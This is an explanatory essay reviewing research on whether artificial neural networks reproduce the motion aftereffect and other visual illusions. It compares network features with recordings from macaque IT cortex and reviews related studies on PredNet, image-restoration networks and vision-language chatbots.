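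The preprint doesn't specify which recordings the group used to fit B, but they were presumably the ones without stripes. A static network's features are the same with or without stripes, so a B fitted to the responses after the stripes would have learned to undo the change.

According to the preprint, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and the SimCLR network then gave positions further left after the rightward transformation and further right after the leftward one. The preprint shows these results in scatterplots, but its text doesn't report an average shift or a statistical test. Readers therefore can't tell whether the networks' shift was closer to the 0.33 degrees in people or the 0.84 degrees in IT, or much smaller than both.

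### The stripes' effect and the mapping error

A and B are imperfect, so sending features to IT and back changes them even if T does nothing. The total shift has two parts:

w · (B T A f − f) = w · (B T A f − B A f) + w · (B A f − f)

The first part on the right comes from the stripes and the second from the mapping error.

Suppose a network has two units that respond to a bear at 6 and 4, and the decoder subtracts the second from the first, which puts the bear 2 degrees right of centre. Two sites in IT respond to the same picture at 30 and 20. Rightward stripes reduce the first site's response to 24, and leftward stripes reduce the second's to 16. A perfect B would divide each site's response by 5. A poorer one might estimate each unit's response as 3 + 0.1 × the site's response. (All the numbers are invented.)

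| | Responses in IT | Units after mapping back | Decoded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stripes | 30 and 20 | 6.0 and 5.0 | 1.0° |
| Rightward stripes | 24 and 20 | 5.4 and 5.0 | 0.4° |
| Leftward stripes | 30 and 16 | 6.0 and 4.6 | 1.4° |

Measured from its original position at 2 degrees, the bear moved left by 1.6 degrees with rightward stripes and by 0.6 degrees with leftward stripes. One degree of each shift is mapping error. Without it, rightward stripes moved the bear 0.6 degrees left and leftward stripes moved it 0.4 degrees right. The left-minus-right difference is 1 degree with or without the error, because subtraction cancels it.

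The preprint's scatterplots compare the position after the leftward transformation with the position after the rightward one. Mapping error moves a point along the diagonal where the two are equal, so any distance from the diagonal comes from T. This is good evidence that the two transformations had different effects, but it doesn't show that they moved objects in opposite directions from a common starting point. Showing that would require comparing both with features sent through A and B alone, a control the preprint doesn't mention. In IT, the shift after leftward stripes was too small to distinguish from zero, so there is little reason to expect a clear one in the networks.

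The mapping error is probably large. The York group modelled the step from IT back to the network on *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), which found that network features predict IT responses much better than IT responses predict network features. Between two monkeys, prediction works equally well in both directions, so the imbalance reflects a real mismatch between networks and brains. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) found that responses from 168 IT sites explained only 12% of the variance in a SimCLR network's units. Changing how the network spread its variance across its features during training raised this to 29%. That study used a different layer and a different kind of regression from the York group, so the 12% may not carry over exactly, but it also used 3,200 pictures,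 compared with the York group's 40.

### What does a shift in the networks show?

The networks were likely to show the shift because the transformation T comes from responses that already contain it. A network needs to contribute very little. If it were replaced with a single number, the object's true horizontal position, A would predict IT's response from that number, T would apply the effect of the stripes, and B would estimate the position from the result, much as the group's decoder did for the monkeys. The "neuralized" number would shift in the same direction as the position decoded from IT, even though it involves no vision.

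The neuralization result shows that the networks and IT share some of their position information. If a network's position information lay entirely in features that IT responses don't predict, changing the IT responses would not have changed the decoded position.

Neuralization worked in three networks, but the repetition adds limited support because linear mappings tend to hide differences between networks. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) used linear regression to compare a range of networks with recordings from primate visual cortex, and very different designs scored almost the same, with a standard deviation under 0.03. A stricter version of neuralization could pair each network unit with a single site in IT and give the unit that site's adaptation. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) calls one-to-one matching particularly stringent but notes that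 brains also differ from one another, so the fair standard would be how well the same procedure transfers the shift from one monkey to another.

Neuralization also copies any fault in the recordings. If eye movements or changes in the electrodes caused part of the shift in IT, T includes that part.

In the preprint, the group acknowledges the main limitation, calling its approach "externally engineered" and leaving open whether a network could develop such dynamics itself. The abstract makes a stronger claim, presenting the result as evidence of a "missing computational ingredient". The group has described the change that networks lack, but only for three seconds of stripes moving left or right. For ten seconds of stripes, or stripes moving upward, they would have to record from the monkeys again, whereas a model of the cause should predict those results without new recordings.

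### Joining motion to form

Yakubovskaya and colleagues suspect that networks mainly lack an interaction between motion and form, combined with units whose responsiveness depends on what they have recently seen. They suggest adding modules like MT that feed into layers like IT. In its simplest form, such a network might calculate

position = position from form + k × (R − L)

where R and L are the responses of units tuned to rightward and leftward motion. If both respond to a still bear at 10, motion adds nothing. If rightward stripes have reduced R to 7 and k is 0.05, the bear shifts 0.15 degrees left. Leftward stripes shift it 0.15 degrees right, and the left-minus-right difference is 0.30 degrees. (I.e. about the human figure, but only because of the choice of k.)

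This works only if k is positive. It plausibly would be, because of the processing delay that Nijhawan pointed to. A network that had to locate moving objects from slightly old frames should learn to shift them forward. The same k would also displace a rightward-drifting pattern to the right, as happens in people. One could test this by setting k using one effect and checking whether it predicts the size of the other.

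Connecting motion to form isn't enough to produce the illusion without adaptation. SlowFast already has connections from its Fast stream to its Slow stream, but its units' responses don't weaken with use. They do in the network Vinken, Boix and Kreiman built in *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks captures dynamics of adaptation*, and the effects build up from layer to layer, but that network doesn't detect the direction of motion.

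The obvious experiment is to add this kind of suppression to SlowFast's Fast stream. If a position shift appeared, cutting the connections between the streams should remove it. The shift might well go the wrong way, because training SlowFast to label actions doesn't particularly favor a positive k. In that case, the next step would be to retrain it to locate moving objects.

Researchers could also start from a network built to estimate motion. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* that recent networks of this kind reproduce some illusions involving moving patterns. *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions* reports that, of ten such networks, a biologically inspired one called Dual matched people most closely, though only partly. That test used Rotating Snakes,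 a still pattern that seems to turn, so it doesn't show how Dual would respond after prolonged motion.

### Silencing MT or V4

The York group proposes testing whether IT's shift depends on motion areas by temporarily silencing MT or V4 during adaptation. The timing of the silencing is important. The table gives the expected result for each of three places where the stripes might have their lasting effect.

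| Where the stripes have their lasting effect | MT silent only during the stripes | MT silent only during the picture |
|---|---|---|
| MT | Shift disappears | Shift disappears |
| V1, reaching IT through MT | Shift remains | Shift disappears |
| V4 or IT, driven by MT | Shift disappears | Shift remains |

Silencing MT only while the stripes are on could therefore leave the shift intact even if MT is essential to it. This is a realistic possibility because Kohn and Movshon's recordings suggest that much of MT's adaptation comes from V1. In Barrett, McGraw and Walsh's experiment in people, magnetic pulses over MT just after adaptation greatly reduced the position shift, which favours the first two rows.

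Drugs that silence a brain area generally last too long to silence it only while the stripes are shown or only while the picture is shown. Optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons, can act within milliseconds. The preprint mentions both methods.

Silencing V4 would be harder to interpret. V4 supplies much of IT's input, so IT's responses would change even without stripes, and the original decoder might no longer work. The group would need to record a new baseline with V4 silent and fit a new decoder to it.

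Silencing neurons can also show that an illusion depends on them without showing where it begins. When a blank interval interrupts a moving pattern, fruit flies, like mammals, can respond as if the motion had reversed. *Afterimages drive a shared visual motion-reversal illusion in Drosophila* (2026) reports that silencing the flies' direction-selective T4 and T5 neurons abolished this reversal. But the researchers also found signs of an afterimage in upstream neurons, and preventing afterimages removed the illusion too, so it began before T4 and T5. Similarly, if silencing MT abolished IT's shift, the shift could still have begun before MT. This is a good reason to record from several areas at once, as the York group also suggests.

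### Suppression and divisive normalization

Yakubovskaya and colleagues name divisive normalization as one possible way to make suppression differ across units. In divisive normalization, a neuron's response depends on its own input relative to the combined input of a group of neurons. The standard formula is

response of neuron i = dᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ dⱼⁿ)

dᵢ is the input driving neuron i, and the sum covers all neurons in the group. The weight cᵢⱼ sets how strongly neuron j suppresses neuron i, σ keeps the response small when all inputs are weak, and n controls how steeply responses rise.

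A simple example has one rightward and one leftward neuron, with n = 1, σ = 5 and every c equal to 0.5. If a still picture drives each at 10, each responds at 10 / (5 + 10), or 0.67. If fatigue earlier in the pathway reduces the rightward neuron's input to 7, the denominator falls to 13.5 for both neurons. The rightward neuron's response drops to 0.52, and the leftward neuron's rises to 0.74 even though its input hasn't changed. This matches what Petersen, Baker and Allman found in the MT neurons of owl monkeys.

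This formula has no memory, so normalization alone would give the same response to the same picture every time. Something else has to keep a record of the stripes, either fatigue in earlier neurons or a denominator that includes recent activity. Such a denominator would have to depend on direction, just as fatigue does.

Changing the contrast of the test picture would help distinguish the two accounts. At a quarter of the contrast, the inputs in the example become 1.75 and 2.5. The difference between the two neurons then falls to a quarter of its earlier value without normalization, but only to about half with it. McGraw, Whitaker and colleagues found in 2002 that the human position shift depends little on contrast, which fits normalization somewhat better. Repeating the monkey recordings with low-contrast and high-contrast pictures would show whether the same is true of IT.

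Moving pictures could also provide a wider test of a network. Stocker and Simoncelli, in *Visual motion aftereffects arise from a cascade of two isomorphic adaptation mechanisms*, explain people's errors in judging speed and direction after adaptation by combining a mechanism that depends on the adapter's direction with one that doesn't. Each mechanism produces its own pattern of errors. A network with the right kind of suppression should reproduce both patterns, which a test with a stationary bear can't reveal.

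### Feedback

Another possibility in the preprint is that feedback from the frontal or parietal lobes reshapes IT's responses. The group could begin to test this with its existing recordings by dividing the 100-millisecond window into, say, five steps and decoding position separately in each to see when the shift begins. A shift in the earliest responses would point to signals from earlier areas, or to a change within IT before the picture appeared. A shift that grew over the window would favour feedback or interactions among IT neurons.

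A gradual shift wouldn't be surprising, because Kar has found that IT at first responds to moving objects mainly according to their appearance, and only later codes motion independently of appearance. The preprint suggests recording from different layers of IT to distinguish between feedback and signals from earlier areas, and disturbing the local circuits with drugs or optogenetics to test for interactions within IT. Silencing a frontal area while the picture is on would test feedback more directly.

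Feedback connections don't guarantee an aftereffect in an artificial network, since ConvRNN has them but no aftereffect. The informative experiment would be to remove the feedback from a network that does have an aftereffect.

### Training on the right task

The group also recommends training networks on perceptual tasks, such as estimating position under adaptation. This could easily become another form of neuralization. If researchers train a network to give the positions people report after watching stripes, the training answers already contain the illusion, so success would show only that the network can learn those answers.

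A better test would leave the illusion out of training. For example, one could train a recurrent network to judge the motion of objects while the sensitivity of its rightward and leftward units drifted slowly at random. If both directions were equally common overall, the network should learn to correct any lasting imbalance. Thirty seconds of real rightward motion should then mislead it. An aftereffect would support the idea that adaptation is a form of recalibration. A second network, trained with a penalty on total activity, could test efficient coding in the same way. *What Do Deep Neural Networks Reveal About the Neural Mechanisms* (Layton, 2026) uses networks similarly, to find out which training objectives lead to the kind of tuning seen in MSTd, a motion area close to MT.

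Training a network to predict video might also produce the illusion. *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways* (Bai, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,280 networks with neural recordings from monkeys. Networks trained to predict missing parts of natural videos matched the recordings best. But the clips lasted only 400 milliseconds, so the match doesn't show that these networks would adapt to several seconds of motion as monkeys do.

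Yakubovskaya and colleagues also suggest fitting a network's dynamics directly to the way IT neurons adapt. Whether this would explain anything depends on which recordings they use. Fitting the network to responses after the stripes would build the shift in by hand again. The shift would be a prediction if they fitted the network only to responses from the three seconds when the stripes were on the screen, and it then misplaced the bear in the correct direction.

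## Are newer video networks closer to the primate brain?

Newer video networks are somewhat closer to the primate brain. In the York laboratory's latest comparison, networks trained to predict video matched IT cortex more closely than networks trained to label actions, such as SlowFast. But no network reproduced how IT's response to a moving object changes within a fraction of a second, and nobody appears to have tested for the motion aftereffect in the kind of network that matches best.

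### How researchers score a network against IT

Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and to a network. For each recording site, they fit a weighted sum of the network's features to the site's responses to most of the pictures. They then use those weights to predict the site's responses to the remaining pictures. (Neuralization starts with the same step.) The score is the share of the variation in the site's responses that the predictions account for.

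Even a perfect model can't predict noise, so a common correction divides by the reliability of the recordings:

explained variance = r² / reliability

Here r is the correlation between predicted and measured responses. If r is 0.6 and the reliability is 0.72, the network explains 0.36/0.72, or half, of what any model could explain. With videos, researchers can repeat the calculation for successive slices of time.

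Mineault (2026) writes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that the best networks explain about half of the variance in IT neurons, and that scores have been at similar levels for ten years. Networks have become far better at naming objects in that time. Mineault cites work by Linsley, Feng and Serre in which networks with more than about 70% accuracy explained less of the neural variance than less accurate ones did.

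The scores also depend on what the monkeys are doing. Most benchmarks use recordings from animals that just look at pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares such recordings with ones from two macaques that had to tell objects apart, and argues that passive viewing can hide computations that a task brings out. The monkeys in the aftereffect experiment also viewed passively, while the people had to locate the object.

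### The 2014 result

Networks first rivalled IT cortex at object recognition more than a decade ago. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), Cadieu, Hong and colleagues used 1,960 pictures of 49 objects in seven categories, each object shown in 40 combinations of position, size, pose and background. They recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques, then compared how well a classifier could sort the pictures by category from the IT responses and from each network's features.

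To make the comparison fair, Cadieu and colleagues used as many network features as recording sites and added noise to the features to match the noise in the recordings. The latest networks, including AlexNet, rivalled the inferior temporal cortex, while older models inspired by the visual system were far behind. The researchers left open whether the networks and the brain worked by similar mechanisms.

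The experiment gave one number per site for each picture, the average response from 70 to 170 milliseconds over 47 repetitions. Such experiments normally shuffle the pictures, so each picture follows a different one each time, and averaging removes most of the preceding picture's effect. A network with no memory could therefore get a perfect score, which is how AlexNet could rival IT in 2014 despite having no way to show an aftereffect.

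Measuring the response over time showed some of what the average had hidden. *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) found that networks without feedback explained less than 20% of the variance in IT responses between 150 and 200 milliseconds, when many of the pictures that are hardest for networks became recognisable from IT activity. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) compared when each object became recognisable in IT with when it did so in CORnet-S, a network with feedback, and found a correlation of 0.25. Networks without feedback scored 0 because they have no timing to compare.

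### Three hundred milliseconds of video

In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) moved from still pictures to video. They recorded from 131 IT sites while two monkeys watched naturalistic 300-millisecond clips of 18 frames each. They compared the responses with those of static networks run frame by frame, recurrent networks and video networks.

Static networks predicted a significant share of the early response, from about 90 to 180 milliseconds, but did much worse on the late response, from about 480 to 570 milliseconds. Video networks were modestly but reliably better at predicting the late response, while recurrent networks did no better than static ones. At some sites, a static network best predicted the early response and a video network best predicted the late one.

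If those times count from the start of the clip, the late window begins 180 milliseconds after the clip ends. IT's activity by then depends on frames no longer on the screen, so it makes sense that networks which combine frames would have an advantage.

In a harder test, the group used 83 of the sites to train a decoder to read an object's direction of motion from late IT responses to ordinary clips, and trained similar decoders on the networks' features. These decoders were small recurrent networks that read a sequence, not weighted sums. The group then applied them, without retraining, to "appearance-free" clips, in which random pixel values move as the original object did. Any single frame looks like television static, and only the movement carries information.

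On ordinary clips, video networks did better than static and recurrent ones. On appearance-free clips, the IT decoder still worked, but the video networks' decoders fell to chance. This shows that the networks represented motion differently when the object's appearance was gone, while IT kept enough of the same code for one decoder to work on both kinds of clip. The networks may not have lost the motion altogether, since a decoder trained on the appearance-free clips might have found it.

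Wildes and colleagues found that people can also recognise actions in videos like these. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026) reports accuracy well above chance even without practice, and identifies a flaw in an earlier kind of appearance-free video. If the background stays still, the moving region stands out and can reveal the outline of a person or object. The paper's new random-dot videos greatly reduce this cue. Dunnhofer and colleagues appear to have made their clips in the earlier way, so IT may have been responding partly to shapes that the movement revealed.

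### What video networks do get right

Video networks sometimes depend on past frames much as IT does. Chuaqui and colleagues showed macaques 200 videos, some in natural order and some with the same frames scrambled. They used the activity of 119 IT neurons to estimate how long an object had been visible. The estimates correlated with the true durations at 0.68 for natural order and 0.60 for scrambled frames. The order would make no difference if IT only registered whether the object was present in each frame.

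The drop was 0.068 for video networks, which was not significantly different from the drop in IT. The drop for static networks was 0.007, which was not significant. The video networks' estimates were still less accurate than IT's overall.

Another preprint from the laboratory is closer to the aftereffect experiment because it concerns where objects are. In *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks*, Dunnhofer, Uwisengeyimana and Kar used films of camouflaged animals. People estimated an animal's position and size more accurately when it moved. Several video networks also did so, but static networks didn't. The networks that matched IT more closely behaved more like people.

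This is the best reason to expect that a network that matches IT more closely would come nearer to having the illusion. But training can reward a network for using earlier frames to detect a camouflaged animal, because they make its answer more accurate. When people have watched stripes for three seconds, they become less accurate by using earlier frames.

### Predictive world models

A predictive world model is a network that learns by predicting parts of a video it hasn't been given, such as what comes next. A single frame of a football in mid-air doesn't show which way the ball is going, so the network has to compare frames to predict where the ball will be. Labelling the action in a video often doesn't require comparing frames.

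In August 2026, Kar compared this kind of network with networks trained for recognition, for segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object) and for optic flow (estimating how each part of the image moves). The comparison used both human perception and IT recordings. Combining information over time improved the networks' representations of objects. When the videos' appearance was disrupted but their motion was kept, people and IT remained robust, while most video recognition networks did poorly.

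The predictive world models generalised well and also came closest to IT. So although every network in the January study failed, that result no longer holds for video networks as a whole.

No network in Kar's comparison reproduced IT's progression from coding appearance to coding motion, not even the world models that had performed best when the appearance changed.

The aftereffect may have exposed a different gap from this one. Yakubovskaya and colleagues found that the position signal had already shifted in responses between 70 and 170 milliseconds, nearly the same as the early window in the January study. If IT's motion code develops later, the shift probably doesn't depend on it, and the stripes more likely changed the neurons or their inputs before the picture appeared. A network could therefore acquire the late motion code and still show no aftereffect.

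### Neurons that switch within a response

Other laboratories have confirmed that neurons can change what they respond to partway through a response. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes a *Nature* study by Yuelin Shi, Doris Tsao and colleagues. They showed three macaques thousands of pictures of faces and other objects while recording from face patches, clusters of IT neurons that respond strongly to faces.

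At first, the neurons responded to general features such as roundness, whatever the object was. After about 100 milliseconds, they became less responsive to those features and more responsive to details of faces, such as the distance between the eyes. Pictures of other objects didn't cause this change. When the researchers reconstructed faces from the recordings, the later responses gave more information about whose face it was.

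Shi and Tsao interpret this as a move from detecting a face to telling faces apart. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist who was not involved, suggests that it could equally reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience. Either way, a network that processes a picture in a single pass can't make such a switch, because each unit gives only one response. The article's comparison is with convolutional networks of that kind, so it leaves open whether a video network or a world model might switch similarly.

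The switch also falls inside the window that Yakubovskaya and colleagues averaged over. Most of their sites were probably not in face patches, but if other IT neurons change their tuning just as quickly, the average mixes two codes. Tsao's group is now investigating whether the switch comes from local circuits or from feedback, a question that is also unresolved for the aftereffect. The group's first findings are more consistent with local circuits.

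*The ferret higher visual cortex encodes different features of naturalistic motion* (Boubenec, 2026) reports that neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the ferret cortex encoded the orientation and spacing of moving textures within 190 milliseconds, and their direction later. The study used textures rather than objects, but it would be odd if the delay in coding motion occurred only in IT.

### Equal scores from different networks

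Two networks can predict a neuron's responses equally well for different reasons. For example, if a neuron responds to round shapes, one network might predict its responses from roundness and another from the soft shading that round things usually have in photographs. The two would score almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their predictions would differ on an image with soft shading and no round shapes.

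A Harvard group applied this idea in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026). Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues used each network to create series of images that should make a neuron fire at 11 different rates, some far outside its usual range. They showed the images to monkeys while recording from the neurons. Networks that had seemed equally good at predicting responses differed in how well their images controlled those responses.

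The stripes are a similar test. They put the visual system into a state that ordinary benchmarks rarely cover, and a high score on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to how a network will respond in that state.

Scores on video have the same weakness if the current picture accounts for most of the variation. Say that 95% of the explainable variation in a site's responses comes from the current picture and 5% from what came before. (The numbers are invented.)

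| | Share of the picture's effect explained | Share of the past's effect explained | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 50% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Network B | 45% | 100% | 47.75% |

The scores are nearly equal, even though A has no memory and B has exactly the right one. The clips in the January study also lasted only a tenth as long as the stripes in a single aftereffect trial, so a network could score well on them without anything that builds up over seconds.

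### Would a world model show the aftereffect?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of the motion aftereffect in a predictive world model. (Researchers have tried other illusions on PredNet, an older network that predicts video frames.)

A world model might well shift the bear the wrong way. If it has learned that things moving right tend to keep moving right, it might place the bear too far right after rightward stripes, which would make the left-minus-right difference negative. People make this kind of error while the motion is still on the screen, and the opposite error after it stops.

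There is some evidence that training alone can give a network biases from the past. For *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness* (2026), researchers trained recurrent networks to remove noise from natural videos. On sequences of five frames with a moderate amount of noise, the average error was 0.0052 with memory and 0.0060 when the researchers cleared the memory and supplied only the last frame. The advantage grew as they added noise. (Clearing the memory of a network that has learned to rely on it is a harsh comparison. A network trained on single frames might have done better.)

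The researchers then froze the networks and tested them with simple striped patches and dots. The networks had developed serial dependence without being trained to. In people, this bias usually pulls perception towards what they have just seen. It is useful when the input is noisy and the world changes slowly, because the last frame is then a good guide to the current one.

The motion aftereffect shifts perception away from the motion just seen, so it probably requires more than a memory that averages over frames. A world model could have learned such a mechanism if it helped predict the training videos, but neither accurate prediction nor a close match to IT guarantees that the model did.

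The test would be fairly easy to run with the York group's procedure if the frames were close enough together to preserve the direction of motion and the network accepted clips long enough to include all three seconds of stripes.

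## Do other AI systems see illusions that people see?

Some do. Networks trained to predict video, clean up photographs or find the outlines of objects make some of the same errors as people about rotation, brightness, colour and tilt. Chatbots that accept pictures often give the textbook answer about a famous illusion, but many give the same answer when the picture has been altered to make that answer wrong. Unlike the motion aftereffect, none of these results depends on what the system received several seconds earlier.

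### Three meanings of "seeing an illusion"

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. Researchers could have three quite different reasons for claiming that a machine sees this illusion.

Researchers might find a bias in the network's internal features. To look for one, they train a decoder to estimate length from the network's responses to plain lines, then apply it to lines with arrowheads. If the estimates differ for lines of equal length, the features contain the illusion, even if the network doesn't use them to judge length. The York group looked for the motion aftereffect this way, and *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychology experiments on networks, suggests the same method for an illusion of tilt.

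Researchers might instead find a bias in a trained output, such as a repaired photograph or the next frame of a video. This is weak evidence that a network sees an illusion if its training answers already contained it. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that Kubota and colleagues trained on people's judgements of illusions, so human-like answers were the goal.

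If a chatbot writes that two lines in an illusion are equal, it may have compared them, or it may be repeating what its training text says about that drawing. One answer can't show which happened, because the wording would be the same in both cases.

### PredNet and the rotating snakes

PredNet learns by predicting the next frame of a video. Each of its four layers predicts its own input, and only the prediction error passes up to the next layer. The design follows predictive coding, a theory that the brain works in much the same way.

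In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (2018), Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues trained a neural network on about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. They then gave it 20 copies of Rotating Snakes, a still drawing of coloured rings that seem to turn, and had it predict the next three frames. The correct prediction is another copy of the drawing, so any movement between the predicted frames comes from the network.

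The predicted rings turned in the direction that people report. A control drawing with the same shapes and colours, arranged so that people see it as still, produced no rotation. In a drawing with four rings, each turned the correct way, but the average movement was only 0.081 pixels per frame, compared with 0.013 in the control. The network could predict a real propeller's rotation after training on about 40,000 frames, but needed about 400,000 to reproduce the illusion.

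Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, repeated the result with a network that Watanabe's group had shared. They then trained ten new copies on the same videos from different random starting weights. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite, and five predicted weak motion or no rotation. None predicted rotation for a greyscale version of the illusion, which people do see rotate, and neither did ten more networks trained on greyscale video.

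This is a serious problem for the idea that predictive coding explains the illusion, because all the copies had the same design, goal and training videos. The networks that predicted video better also tended to show slightly less illusory motion. (People vary too. Kirubeswaran and Storrs cite a study of an older pattern in which 41% of viewers saw no motion, saw it run the other way or saw it change direction. But most people agree about Rotating Snakes.)

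PredNet also makes errors that people don't. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) tested a similar network on 1,500 pictures in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*. The network generally predicted more motion for motion illusions than for ordinary paintings and photographs, but it also predicted motion in a few pictures that look still to people, according to the study's 2021 preprint.

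Prediction may not be necessary either. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, derive the illusion from standard motion detectors whose responses level off before the model adds them together. Their model requires no learning. However, Rosario and colleagues tested networks that had only simple detectors of this general kind, and those networks failed to show the rotation. Their best network, Dual, partially showed it when the drawing jumped slightly, as its image does on the retina during a small eye movement. Dual often got the direction wrong for red and green rings.

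### A flash that lags behind

PredNet also shows something like the flash-lag effect, Nijhawan's illusion in which a moving object appears ahead of a stationary one flashed beside it. *A neural network trained to predict future video frames* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2018) tested this with a bar that rotated 6 degrees per frame and a second bar that flashed in line with it every sixth frame. In the frames PredNet predicted just after a flash, the flashed bar trailed the rotating one by an average of 6.8 degrees.

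Most of this gap follows from the task. PredNet forecasts the next frame, by which time the rotating bar has moved. On average, the forecast put that bar 1.4 degrees behind its true position in that frame, or about 4.6 degrees forward from its last position. The gap would therefore have been about 4.6 degrees even if PredNet had left the flashed bar where it was.

This counts as an illusion only if a network's forecast is comparable to what a person sees now. The two are comparable under the predictive account of flash-lag, which holds that what we see is a forecast that makes up for the brain's own delays. The experiment relies on this comparison but doesn't test it.

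Lotter and colleagues also tested internal features with an illusion in which four discs, each missing a wedge, suggest a square whose edges aren't there. Units in an early layer responded to the missing edges one time step later than to drawn ones, and neurons in the monkey's primary visual cortex show a similar delay. The response to the illusion was about a third stronger than the response to discs rotated so that no square appears (an index of 0.14, calculated as the difference between the two responses divided by their sum). The illusion produced the stronger response in every layer they examined, but the difference was statistically significant in only half of the comparisons.

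### Brightness and colour in a single picture

A grey square looks darker on a white background than on a black one. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) reported that networks trained to clean up photographs can make the same kind of error. In a longer study, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained six small networks to recover original photographs from copies with added noise, blur or both.

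They then gave the networks five black-and-white illusions and compared their outputs for physically identical patches. The table shows how many of the five illusions shifted the output in the same direction as human perception.

| Training task | Two hidden layers | Four hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | 4 | 3 |
| Removing blur | 5 | 4 |
| Removing both | 5 | 5 |

A 17-layer network that another group had built to remove noise managed only two, and its shifts were very small.

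Removing blur gives the simplest explanation of how such an error can arise. Blur mixes light from neighbouring points. If each point in a blurred photograph is 80% its own brightness and 20% that of its neighbours (invented figures), the way to recover the original is

original = (measured − 0.2 × neighbours) / 0.8

When this formula is applied to a picture that was already sharp, it corrects for blur that isn't there. A grey point with a brightness of 100 comes out as (100 − 40)/0.8 = 75 next to a white area at 200, and as 125 next to a black area at 0. People likewise report that the same grey looks darker next to white than next to black.

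Removing noise can cause the opposite error. Neighbouring points in photographs usually have similar brightness, so when one point differs from those around it, part of the difference is probably noise, and the best guess of its true brightness is closer to that of its surroundings. People's judgements also shift towards the surroundings in some illusions.

Neither calculation needs memory of earlier pictures. Training stores the statistics of photographs in the network's weights, which then stay fixed. The training photographs therefore affect the result only as a long-term average, which is the same for every test picture.

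In *Color Visual Illusions*, Hirsch and Tal (2020) use image statistics more directly. Their model uses a large collection of real photographs to calculate how likely a small patch of a picture is, and they use this likelihood to explain illusions of lightness and colour. They can also run the model in reverse to turn ordinary photographs into new illusions. According to a short overview in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), researchers have since found brightness shifts in image generators too.

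A network's errors can go in the same direction as a person's but differ in size. To compare sizes, Gomez-Villa and colleagues copied a standard experiment in which a person adjusts a patch on a neutral background until it matches one in a coloured surround. They adjusted the patch until the network's response to it matched its response to the one in the coloured surround. This puts the network's error in the same units as a person's, without assuming that the output picture is what the network "sees". By this measure, the networks differed considerably from people.

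### Tilt

Surrounding stripes can also change how tilted a patch of stripes looks. When the angle between the patch and the surround is small, the patch seems to lean away from the surround, most strongly at around 20 degrees. At around 70 to 80 degrees, it seems to lean slightly towards the surround.

Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural circuits for contour detection*, built γ-Net, a network that finds the outlines of objects in photographs. Its units suppress or strengthen one another over eight time steps, following a model of circuits in the visual cortex. After training on outlines alone, it showed the tilt illusion, while leading contour networks without feedback did not. When the researchers corrected the illusion, γ-Net became worse at finding outlines.

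The small-angle illusion arises from an imbalance much like the one behind the motion aftereffect. Vertical stripes excite units tuned slightly left and slightly right of vertical about equally. A surround that leans right suppresses the units tuned to the right more, so the patch seems to lean left. In γ-Net, the imbalance comes from another part of the same picture rather than from earlier motion, as it does in the aftereffect.

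γ-Net runs all eight of its steps on one picture, and its activity starts from zero with the next, so its feedback doesn't give it a memory of earlier pictures. It can show the tilt illusion but not the tilt aftereffect, in which people look at tilted stripes before they see the test stripes.

### Chatbots and famous drawings

Chatbots that handle pictures are vision-language models, which combine a vision network with a language model. Some early evidence suggested they did more than repeat familiar answers. In Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?*, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos describes informal tests of GPT-4V, a 2023 model from OpenAI. The model often named the colours people see instead of the pixels' actual colours, even in new photographs, such as one of sashimi that still looks pink under a blue filter.

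GPT-4V can't have memorized the answer for that photograph during training, because nobody had posted it online. But its answer could have been based on the fact that sashimi is usually pink. A filtered photograph of an object with no usual colour, such as a plastic cup, would be a better test.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) found strong evidence that AI systems gave answers that weren't based on the pictures. Ullman removed the trick from ten famous illusions. In the altered Müller-Lyer drawing, for example, one line really was much longer. An ordinary duck replaced the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Ullman calls these pictures illusion-illusions because only a machine would mistake them for illusions.

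Of the eight models, the three that best recognised the real illusions (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini) also called most of the altered pictures illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they called all or nearly all of the altered pictures illusions. They also described some plain control pictures as illusions. The other five models answered poorly on all three kinds of picture. The test used only ten illusions, and the models are now outdated, but the pattern is hard to explain if the models were judging the pictures themselves.

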